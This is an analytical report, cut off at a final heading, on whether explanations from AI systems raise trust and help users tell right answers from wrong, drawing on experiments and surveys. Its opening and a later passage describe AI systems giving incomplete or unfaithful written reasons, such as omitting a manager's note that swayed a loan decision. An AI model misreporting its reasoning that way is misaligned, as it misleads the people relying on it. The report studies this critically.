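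Suppose a note in the applicant's file says that the branch manager wants fewer loans this quarter. The note tips the software toward declining the loan, but the software's written reasons mention only debt. Debt may well have counted too, so the reasons are incomplete rather than invented. But the officer would have judged the recommendation very differently if they had known about the note.

### Feeling informed

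Written reasons can be readable without reflecting how a model reached its answer, so they can make a system seem more transparent when it isn't. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) provide fairly direct evidence of this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Groups of 25 read different kinds of explanation and rated whether each one helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

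| What participants read | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own chain of thought | 56.5% |
| A summary of that chain of thought | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer, written afterwards by another model | 72.4% |
| Arguments for the answer, written afterwards by another model | 83.0% |

Participants found that the one-sided argument best explained where the answer came from, even though the model that wrote it had played no part in producing the answer. The chain of thought may not have been faithful either, but it came before the answer and could have influenced it. Participants may have preferred a tidy argument to long, untidy reasoning.

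*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests why such ratings go wrong. People have trouble telling whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one, so they may end up thinking more highly of their own understanding as well as of the AI.

This allows another interpretation of the surveys that found a correlation of about 0.5 between perceived transparency and trust. If fluent reasons raise both ratings, the ratings will correlate even among users who have learned nothing true about the system. In Rehman's survey, someone who had read a clear but unfaithful reason would probably have rated the system highly on both explainability and algorithmic transparency.

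### Wrong advice without an explanation

People might follow wrong AI advice whether or not it comes with an explanation, in which case explanations would contribute little to the problem. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier research in which people tended to trust algorithmic recommendations without being told how the algorithm worked.

The best recent evidence for this objection is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. They could always say that they didn't know. Some could also consult an AI model, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that the model would get them wrong. From the second experiment onward, the advice came from a fixed set of 18 stored responses.

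| Experiment | People | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI advice on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: stored advice on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% |

In experiments 2 to 4, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Experiment 2 also measured their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

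Most of the people with AI seem to have copied its advice. One of the 18 stored responses (that the turtle is green) was correct by the researchers' scoring, and another was partly correct. Someone who copied every response would have scored between 6% and 11%, about the same as the people with AI.

Other participants in experiments 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for saying "I don't know". When they could choose whether to see advice, they asked for it less often than people with no money at stake. They got more questions right when AI was available, but said "I don't know" to at most 8% of the questions.

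Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust or compare advice with and without explanations. Some of the advice contained details that could have served as reasons. One response named a crocodile as the figurehead of a pirate ship and added that it suited the film's Egyptian setting. Other responses gave only an answer, for example that the turtle was yellow with black patterns. Participants also had little reason to expect so many errors, and people who usually get good answers from AI could reasonably have relied on it.

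Even so, the experiments suggest that explanations are not the main reason people follow wrong advice. Short answers with at most a sentence or two of detail nearly eliminated "I don't know", so a fuller explanation could add little. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only an answer also accepted about half of the wrong ones.

The objection is weaker against the claim that explanations raise trust. Everyone in the "Trust Junk" experiment saw the model's predictions, so seeing a prediction can't explain the differences between groups. Participants who saw less agreed with the model 69.5% of the time, and those who saw everything agreed about 13 percentage points more often.

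The effect of an explanation may also depend on how much people already trust the source. In the last of their five experiments, Tešić and Hahn found that an explanation raised confidence in a claim more when the speaker was less reliable. If the same is true of software, explanations will make little difference to a loan officer who already accepts nearly every recommendation, and more to one who doubts the system.

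## The view that explanations should help users tell right from wrong

Other researchers judge explanations by whether they lead to calibrated trust, which may mean less trust. If the bank's software is poor, a good explanation should make the loan officer trust it less. If the software is good but sometimes wrong, a good explanation should help the officer notice which recommendations to overrule. Some explanations do only one of these things.

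### Trust that a system deserves

Miller distinguishes *warranted* from *unwarranted* trust. A loan officer's trust is warranted if the software can do what the officer relies on it to do, and if the officer trusts it for that reason. An officer who trusts accurate software because it looks professional is right only by luck, and would trust a bad product with the same design. Distrust can also be unwarranted, as when an officer ignores software that works well. The distinction applies to each task separately. An officer might have good reason to trust the software to predict defaults but not to treat men and women equally.

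Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) similarly write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretable models, whose reasoning people can follow directly, "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". They add that people may decide to distrust these models. An officer who can read the software's rules might stop using the software after finding a rule that rejects every applicant under 25.

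Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models to explanations of opaque ones, because an explanation can misdescribe an opaque model or give it unwarranted authority. They also dispute that interpretable models are generally less accurate. One of their examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree, though it can require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in these have affected its outputs.

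### When understanding a model lowers trust in it

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested how understanding a biased model better affects people's trust in it. Their model recommends whether to approve a loan, based on the applicant's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It strongly favors men, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

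The researchers recruited 818 people online, about three-quarters of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person took one of eleven surveys, all of which covered the same seven scenarios. Three scenarios concerned men, three concerned women, and one compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but received different recommendations. Participants saw charts explaining the recommendations and answered questions that measured three things:

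- **Comprehension** was the number of correct answers about what the model would decide, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed it toward yes or no.
- **Perceived bias** came from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model is fair and whether it includes potentially discriminating factors.
- **Trust** came from ratings of statements and questions, such as whether the model is accurate and how far participants would trust it to decide on a loan for themselves or for others.

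Six of the surveys, with 438 participants, differed only in the type of chart. The table shows the average total scores.

| Chart | What it shows | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars for the weight of each feature, with a table | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Stacked arrows that add up to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | The same contributions in a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
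| ELI5 | A colored table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Graphs of how the output would change with each feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | An if-then rule, with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The four charts that state each feature's influence led to much better comprehension than the two that leave users to infer it, but also to more perceived bias and less trust. Across participants, comprehension and trust correlated at −0.28, so they shared about 8% of their variance.

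This is compatible with the surveys in which perceived transparency and trust rose together. Those surveys measured how well people felt they understood a system, while Kaufman and colleagues tested whether people actually understood it. The researchers also asked participants how well they thought they understood the model, and their answers correlated with actual comprehension at only 0.33.

People who understood the model better seem to have trusted it less because they noticed that it was unfair. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The indirect effect of comprehension on trust through perceived bias was −0.63. The direct effect was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, common-method bias may account for part of the link between perceived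 bias and trust.

Three experiments tested the causes more directly, using the other five surveys and one of the original six. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| What the researchers changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit values to the ceteris-paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
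| Redesigned the chart to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The experiment with the fairer model comes closest to the kind of test Miller recommends, because the researchers changed the model itself and trust rose, as it should have. The fairer model was slightly less accurate (79.0% against 81.4%), so greater accuracy can't explain the rise. The redesigned chart is more worrying because it raised trust even though the model was as biased as before and people understood it about equally well.

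In the "Trust Junk" experiment, extra information raised trust in a biased model, but none of it showed how heavily the model relied on race and gender. The charts in this study did show the influence of sex. The bias was also easy to spot, because sex discrimination is widely known and participants may have been looking for it. Some thought even the fairer model was discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. People might not notice a bias that worked through something less obvious, such as postal codes.

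Participants also trusted the model about 1.26 standard deviations more when they expected it to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them one. This difference was far larger than the effect of any change to the charts.

### How higher acceptance can hide worse judgment

Even a good model makes mistakes, so users also have to decide which of its answers to accept. In an invented example, a model answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. Without explanations, users accept 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. When they reject an answer, they work on the case themselves, and they get half of these cases right. With persuasive explanations, they accept 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. The last column shows what might happen with explanations that make the model's mistakes easier to spot.

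| Measure | No explanations | Persuasive explanations | Explanations that expose mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 91 | 81 |
| Rejected cases that users get right | 10 of 20 | 4.5 of 9 | 9.5 of 19 |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 75% | 25% |
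| Under-reliance rate | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers | 37.5 points | 20 points | 70 points |

The *over-reliance rate* is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and the *under-reliance rate* is the share of right answers that they reject. Subtracting both from 100% gives the gap in the last row, which measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones.

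Persuasive explanations raise acceptance by 11 points but accuracy by only half a point. In every 100 cases, users accept six more right answers and five more wrong ones. They would have got half of these cases right on their own, so accepting the right answers adds three correct decisions and accepting the wrong ones removes two and a half. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrinks from 37.5 to 20 points, so users have become worse at telling right from wrong. Their accuracy is barely above the 80% they would have reached by accepting every answer.

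The explanations that expose mistakes raise accuracy to 85.5% but barely change total acceptance. A researcher who measured only acceptance would conclude that the persuasive explanations worked and that the more useful ones had no effect.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation must help users verify an AI system's answer if it is to expose mistakes. Their standard of success is *complementary performance*, meaning that a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. They argue that explanations rarely achieve this because most describe how the system reached its answer and don't help users check whether that answer is right.

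In the main example for this view, an AI system reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long time, but following a drawn one is quick, and a line that crosses a wall is obviously wrong. A person can therefore accept the good routes and spend their effort on the mazes where the system failed. This can work even if the system is less accurate than the person.

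A feature-importance chart for a loan prediction doesn't let the loan officer check whether the prediction is right. It may show that existing debt counted most, but nobody can deduce from the debt that the applicant will default. Sometimes a chart reveals an absurd reason, such as when a system classified a lung scan by a mark outside the lung. More often, the reason is plausible whether or not the answer is right. The system can also be right for a bad reason, and then the chart may lead the user to reject a correct answer.

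On this argument, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If a system says that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trusted encyclopedia, the quotation confirms the answer, however the system reached it. Faithfulness matters more for judging the model as a whole. The charts of the biased loan model couldn't show whether a particular applicant would repay, but they could show that sex was affecting the recommendations.

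Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three the AI's recommendations and confidence scores were enough to produce this result without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the classifying themselves after the results were known, which could have made the pattern look clearer than it is.

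In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this view more directly with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. In the main task, participants had to find the true exit among four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall.

Drawn routes reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but had no clear effect in the smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same routes but did not reduce over-reliance, because they took more work to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In one group of 15 people, the chart changed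 color where the route crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

Evidence that users can inspect also seems to help with other tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found the underlying evidence more useful than any other information, whether or not they also saw an explanation.

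### Limits of checking

People don't always use an explanation to check the answer. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people reviewing AI advice on shift plans. Explanations drew their attention away from the plan itself, and the researchers conclude that reading the explanation replaced independent checking. Participants liked the explanations, but having them did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted.

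Checking an AI system's answer against its sources can also mislead users. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases where they thought a source supported it, and in 34% of other cases. But when they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the system, compared with 23 of 25 where none did.

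These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers appeared to have support. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions. Still, checking a source helps users only to the extent that they can tell what it supports. This was easy in the maze experiments, because every wrong answer came with a visible error.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) objects to the argument itself. An explanation is computed from the facts of the case and the system's output, so a perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing from it. But people miss things, and an explanation can help by directing them to information they already have. For example, a note that the model is often wrong might make a loan officer look harder at the file, even though it doesn't verify any particular answer.

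Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that counted most raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words also raised it by 7, so part of the benefit may have come from something other than better information. Fok and Weld had classified these highlights as impossible to verify, but they claimed that such explanations wouldn't make people and AI together better than either alone, which can be true even if the explanations improve people's decisions.

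### When trust is too low

Distrust also does harm. A bank that ignores good software will make bad loans, and a doctor who ignores a correct warning may lose a patient. If professionals trust useful systems too little, perhaps explanations should raise their trust by whatever means work.

There is some evidence from radiology that users trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyzes data on 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

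It is harder to show that distrust has caused deaths. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a hospital system where AI checks scans for blood clots in the lungs. These clots kill more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, but patient mortality stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the AI. Some of the rejected flags were probably false alarms, and the researchers can't tell whether radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had just become more willing to defer to it.

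Calibration already requires raising trust where it is too low. Whether persuasion is a good way to do this depends partly on how well users do without the system. In the invented example, if users got only 20% of their rejected cases right, the persuasive explanations would raise accuracy from 74% to 77.8%. If users got 70% right, the explanations would lower accuracy from 84% to 82.3%.

Persuasion therefore works best when users are much worse than the system, but then they may not be needed. If users get only 20% of rejected cases right, accepting every answer would give 80% accuracy. Fok and Weld question whether a person who has learned to trust a better system blindly provides any real oversight, but they accept that persuasion could be useful where the rules require a human decision.

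Persuasive explanations also affect people who already trust the system enough. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while novices are more easily misled by wrong advice. An explanation that made both groups more trusting could help the experienced radiologists and harm the novices.

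Deciding whether trust is too low also requires a standard that users can apply before they know the outcome. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications with the same AI recommendation. One borrower defaults and the other repays, so following the recommendation is right once and wrong once, though nobody could have told the cases apart. They propose that people should rely on a system when they can expect it to do better than they would. By this standard, a person who is right 60% of the time should follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and doing so is not over-reliance even when the system makes a rare mistake.

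Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrated trust is a suitable goal only for well-defined decisions, where the options are fixed and there is a known right answer. Many real decisions are not well defined. A loan officer might trust the software exactly as much as its accuracy warrants and still decide badly, because the best choice was a smaller loan and the software only recommends approving or declining.

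## Whether explanations cause the trust that goes with perceived transparency

Perceived transparency and trust are correlated in surveys, but this doesn't show that perceived transparency causes trust. A bank therefore can't conclude from the surveys that adding explanations to its software would make loan officers trust it more. Experiments are a better test because the researchers decide who sees an explanation. Most of the experiments described here found that explanations raised reported trust, usually by a small amount, but their designs don't rule out other causes.

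### Three readings of one correlation

Suppose a hundred loan officers rate how transparent their bank's software is and how much they trust it, and the two ratings correlate at 0.62. Understanding the software may have led some officers to trust it. But trust may also make the software seem transparent. An officer who has had a year of good recommendations may have stopped puzzling over them, and may call the software's logic clear without ever having looked at it. Some officers may also like the software, or new technology in general, and give it high marks for everything.

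These readings differ in what they predict if the bank changes one thing at a time.

| Reading | Better explanations, same accuracy | Better accuracy, same explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency causes trust | Both ratings rise | Trust may rise, but perceived transparency does not |
| Trust makes a system seem transparent | Perceived transparency may rise, but trust does not | Both ratings rise |
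| A good impression drives both | Both rise only if officers like the software more | Both rise only if officers like the software more |

More than one reading can be true at once. An explanation might raise an officer's trust slightly, and the extra trust might then make the next explanation seem clearer.

Many things could increase both perceived transparency and trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence: Meta-Analytic Findings*, which combines data from 65 articles, found that people trust AI more when it is reliable and when it seems human, and that some predictors of trust have no bearing on performance. A friendly chatbot could easily seem both more open and more trustworthy than a blunt one that gives the same reasons.

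### Common-method bias

Common-method bias comes partly from answering habits, which affect ratings of both transparency and trust. Some people agree with nearly every statement, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some try to keep their answers consistent.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this bias. Suppose answering habits account for a share *m* of the variance in each rating and people's real views account for the rest. If their real views of transparency and trust correlate at *ρ*, then:

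observed correlation = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *ρ*

If *m* is 0.30, ratings of two unrelated qualities will correlate at 0.30. An observed correlation of 0.62 would then correspond to a real one of 0.46, and the 0.485 that Rehman found between algorithmic transparency and trust to a real one of 0.26.

A share of 30% is realistic. *From Willingness to Practice*, a survey of primary-school teachers, attributes about that much of the variance in its answers to the shared method, and Gong and Gong estimated a similar share for AI development tools. But the model assumes that habits inflate the correlation between every pair of ratings equally. Some pairs in Gong and Gong's survey hardly correlated, so the true bias there was probably smaller than the model suggests.

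Survey papers often report a quick statistical check and conclude that the bias is not serious. A survey passes one popular check, Harman's test, if no single factor accounts for more than half of the variance in all the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey on trust in AI, passed with 37% but acknowledges that such tests are not definitive. The teacher survey also passed, with 39%, even though its estimated method variance was large.

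Rehman used a different check, based on how well the other measures in a survey together predict each one. If they predict a share *R*² of its variance, the test statistic is 1/(1 − *R*²), and the usual limit is 3.3. A measure can therefore pass even if the others predict almost 70% of its variance. Trust scored 2.82 in Rehman's survey, so the other seven measures together predict about 65% of its variance. Some of that overlap is presumably real, but the check cannot separate it from overlap caused by bias.

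The checks can also contradict each other. *The mediating roles of employee involvement and quality culture*, a workplace survey, passed the check that Rehman used but failed Harman's test with 61.9%. *Examining the Acceptance of Blockchain by Real Estate Buyers and Sellers* passed Harman's test with 27.9%, although two of its measures correlated above 0.90, a recognized warning sign.

Changing a study's design works better. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* notes that measures taken six months apart are less prone to the bias than measures taken together, though the same people still fill in both. Researchers can also compare two ratings from the same person. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares students' and employees' views of two chatbots, points out that a shared method factor cancels out when one rating is subtracted from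 the other. A loan officer who rates everything one point too high will do so with and without explanations, so the difference between the two ratings will still be accurate. But the difference will be too large if the officer guesses that the researchers expect higher ratings with explanations and rates accordingly.

### The robot guide dog

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from October 2026 in which 12 people followed a four-legged robot along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. As the robot walked, a language model described obstacles and coming moves in phrases of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". After each of six runs, participants rated 14 statements about their trust in the robot and seven about the explanations.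 Trust and satisfaction with the explanations had a suspiciously high correlation of 0.949, which means they shared 90% of their variance.

Two separate attitudes would rarely produce such a high correlation. Every questionnaire score contains some random error, which limits how highly two scores can correlate. If both scales had a reliability of 0.90, which is good, even perfectly related attitudes would normally show a correlation of about 0.90. The participants probably weren't distinguishing much between the robot and its explanations. The small sample doesn't account for the result, since with 12 people the approximate 95% interval is 0.82 to 0.99.

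The correlation also didn't come mainly from differences between explanations. Each participant tried three versions of the system, but the version accounted for only about 4% of the variance in trust and 7% of the variance in satisfaction. Most of the variation must have come from elsewhere, such as differences between generous and strict raters or between good and bad runs. A bad run could lower both scores. Some participants bumped into walls or support beams that the robot had failed to detect, and the system sometimes announced turns that didn't exist.

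The comparison between versions is more useful than the correlation. One version spoke every three seconds, and another spoke every two seconds and drew on a longer record of obstacles. Average satisfaction was 3.74 with the slower version and 3.26 with the faster one, and average trust was 3.81 with the slower version and 3.49 with the faster one. The difference in trust fell just short of significance after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.063). Changing the explanations may have changed trust, but some sighted participants found the faster version excessive, and irritation could have lowered both satisfaction and trust.

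### Holding perceived accuracy constant

Surveys can partly test the idea of a common cause if they measure the suspected cause. In Rehman's survey the obvious suspect is perceived accuracy, since people who think a system is usually right might both trust it and rate it as transparent. A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two measures would correlate among people who gave the same answer on a third. For transparency (*x*), trust (*y*) and perceived accuracy (*z*), the formula is:

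*r*(xy, holding z constant) = (*r*xy − *r*xz × *r*yz) / √[(1 − *r*xz²) × (1 − *r*yz²)]

This formula gives the 0.20 shown earlier for Rehman's survey. Rehman reports the three inputs but not the partial correlation itself:

- Transparency and trust correlate at 0.485.
- Transparency and perceived accuracy correlate at 0.549.
- Perceived accuracy and trust correlate at 0.645.

The numerator is 0.485 − 0.549 × 0.645, or 0.131, and the denominator is √(0.699 × 0.584), or 0.639. Dividing gives 0.20 (approximate 95% interval 0.10 to 0.30), or about 4% of shared variance.

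In the reverse calculation, holding transparency constant reduces the correlation between perceived accuracy and trust only from 0.645 to 0.52. The link between perceived accuracy and trust is therefore mostly independent of transparency, while most of the link between transparency and trust overlaps with perceived accuracy.

The same method can hold two measures constant at once.

| Held constant | Correlation between transparency and trust |
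|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.485 |
| Perceived accuracy | 0.20 |
| Perceived accuracy and self-rated AI literacy | 0.16 |
| Perceived accuracy and understanding | 0.03 |

Self-rated AI literacy may capture some of a person's tendency to give high ratings, but holding it constant as well makes little difference to the association between perceived transparency and trust. Holding understanding constant removes almost all of the remaining association, as expected if visible logic affects trust by helping people feel that they understand. But a general good impression that affected all four ratings could produce the same pattern.

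Whether 0.20 is the right figure depends on where perceived accuracy comes from. If people judge accuracy from experience, it may be a common cause of perceived transparency and trust, and researchers should control for it. But a clear explanation may itself persuade people that the system is accurate. For example, a loan officer who sees that the system took late payments into account might well conclude that it is probably right. In that case, perceived accuracy is a step between transparency and trust, and controlling for it hides part of a real effect.

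In the experiment in *Engaging with AI* (2025), text explanations raised perceived accuracy modestly and visual explanations raised it slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that perceived accuracy is more a common cause of perceived transparency and trust than a step between them, because a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect. The causal part of the link could be smaller or larger than 0.20, and Rehman's survey can't show which.

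### Experiments that add explanations

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* is the most careful of the four experiments in this report that compared a system with and without explanations. Its 128 participants saw charts from seven AI models, on subjects ranging from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. They saw each chart once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, and the researchers varied which came first. Each time, participants rated one statement about understanding the model and one about trusting its prediction. With the explanation, the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale for understanding, and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust.

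The rise in trust seems robust. It was slightly larger among the 75 people who passed every check on attention and honesty. Trust also rose by 0.30 in an earlier sample of 63 people, who read explanations from an older model. Because each person rated the charts both ways, a habit of giving high marks can't explain the difference.

It is less clear that understanding caused the rise in trust. Multiplying the rise in perceived understanding (0.351) by the extra trust that went with each point of it (0.682) gives 0.239, nearly all of the total rise in trust (0.255). However, the researchers measured perceived understanding but did not vary it separately. As *Can AI Help Explain AI?* acknowledges, a logical-sounding text could have created an illusion of understanding. If fluent text made people feel better about the model in general, their ratings of understanding and trust would both rise,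 and the product would be much the same.

The researchers had also asked the language model to mention improvements in accuracy in its explanations where the information was available. The text on faulty circuit boards therefore included the fact that charts of this kind had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading that might increase anyone's trust in a system, even if they understood little of the chart. The circuit-board example was one of the two with the largest rises in trust.

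Correlations between people are a poor guide to what an explanation does. Participants who found the explanations more helpful gave higher ratings overall, with correlations of 0.32 for understanding and 0.28 for trust. But their ratings did not rise significantly more when they received an explanation, with correlations of −0.01 for understanding and 0.10 for trust. A survey would have found the first pair of correlations, which could easily be mistaken for a benefit of helpful explanations.

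*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by learning from earlier attempts. The 213 participants adjusted a simulated egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. They first cooked three eggs with only the system's recommended settings. They then cooked three more with an explanation of which settings to change and within what range, presented as a chart, a set of rules or text. Average trust on Körber's 19-item scale rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The form of the explanation made no significant difference.

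Everyone cooked without explanations first, so practice could have affected the ratings. Participants also did better in the second round, when 54% of their eggs were perfect, compared with 29% in the first. They may have trusted the system more because it had helped them succeed. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly suggest that good results could have influenced how well participants thought they understood the system. A group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much practice contributed.

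Something besides the explanations seems to have raised the trust scores. Körber's scale includes items on familiarity with similar systems and on a person's general willingness to trust automation, and these averages rose too. Judging by the published averages, which are rounded, these items account for roughly half of the increase in the total score. The average for the items on understanding and predictability stayed at 3.3. An explanation of egg settings would not obviously change someone's general attitude to automation, though repeatedly getting well-cooked eggs might.

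The largest effect comes from the loan simulation in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, which divided only 15 participants among four conditions, so each average is based on about four people.

| Average rating | No explanation | Feature importance | Contextual | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.98 | 3.51 | 3.87 | 4.22 |
| Explainability | 2.81 | 3.42 | 3.76 | 4.15 |

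The four pairs of average ratings for explainability and trust correlate at 0.999. This could mean that explainability produces trust, or that participants answered both questionnaires from the same impression. The paper reports a significant difference in trust, but its averages and standard deviations give an *F* statistic of about 2.6 if each of the 15 people counts once, and significance would require about 3.6. The sample was also too small to detect medium effects reliably, although the paper claims it was large enough. Four groups would need about 180 people in total, even at the usual 5% threshold.

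The paper also gives inconsistent numbers for the loan applications, describing five scenarios in one place and 15 for each AI system in another. One strength of the design is that every participant used both a good model, right about 90% of the time, and a bad one, right about 65% of the time. But the published averages combine the two, so they don't show whether explanations raised trust in the bad model as much as in the good one.

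Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, found no significant effect of explanations on trust. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always correct. Another was a language model whose plans were correct half the time. Participants used the language model with and without explanations. In both cases they learned whether the plan was right or wrong, and the explanations also gave the reason, for instance that the robot had failed to move a particular ball.

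This comparison is useful because people learned how accurate each plan was in both conditions, and the explanation added only the reason. Accuracy affected trust much more than the explanation did. After participants learned whether the plans were right, trust averaged 6.27 out of 7 for the conventional program and 3.85 for the language model without explanations.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Ratings of the language model had a standard deviation of more than two points, and each person judged only two plans per planner, so a quarter-point rise could easily have gone unnoticed. Half of the explanations also described a mistake, so the average might not have moved if good explanations raised trust in the correct plans and lowered it in the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations may have helped people adjust their trust by revealing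 the planner's limitations.

Participants judged the plans more accurately with explanations, scoring 1.76 out of 2 compared with 1.52. But they made these judgments after reading the explanation, which revealed whether the plan was right. Without explanations, they had to judge the plan before finding out whether it was right. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, so the experiment doesn't test what a language model would have written about its own plan.

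### Why a small change in transparency produces a smaller one in trust

The next table shows the results converted to a scale from 0 to 100. For the robot, the figures compare the slower version with the faster one, and the third column shows ratings of satisfaction with the explanations.

| Source | People | Rise in perceived understanding or explanation rating | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
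| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | 128 | 9 | 6 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 213 | 14 | 3 |
| Young and colleagues | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* | 15 | 34 | 31 |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | Not measured | No significant change |

Trust rose by less than perceived transparency in every experiment that measured both. This would be expected even if the whole correlation *r* between them were causal. Raising perceived transparency by *s* standard deviations would then raise trust by *r* × *s* standard deviations, which is less than *s* because *r* is less than 1.

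Suppose an explanation raises perceived transparency by 0.4 of a standard deviation. The table shows the expected rise in trust under three assumptions about how much of the link between perceived transparency and trust is causal. The last column gives the number of people an experiment would need, with half of them seeing the explanation, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

| Causal part of the link | Rise in trust, in standard deviations | People needed |
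|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.25 | About 510 |
| 0.485 | 0.19 | About 830 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | About 4,900 |

An experiment in which everyone rates the system both ways can manage with far fewer people, as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* did.

This helps explain why, in an experiment with 235 employees in China, those who read a system's reasons rated it about half a point more transparent but did not trust it significantly more. If half a point was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the correlation of 0.38 between perceived transparency and trust was entirely causal, trust would have risen by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. An experiment of that size would fail to detect such a small rise about four times in five. The result is therefore compatible with disclosure either raising trust or having no effect on it.

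### The meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis

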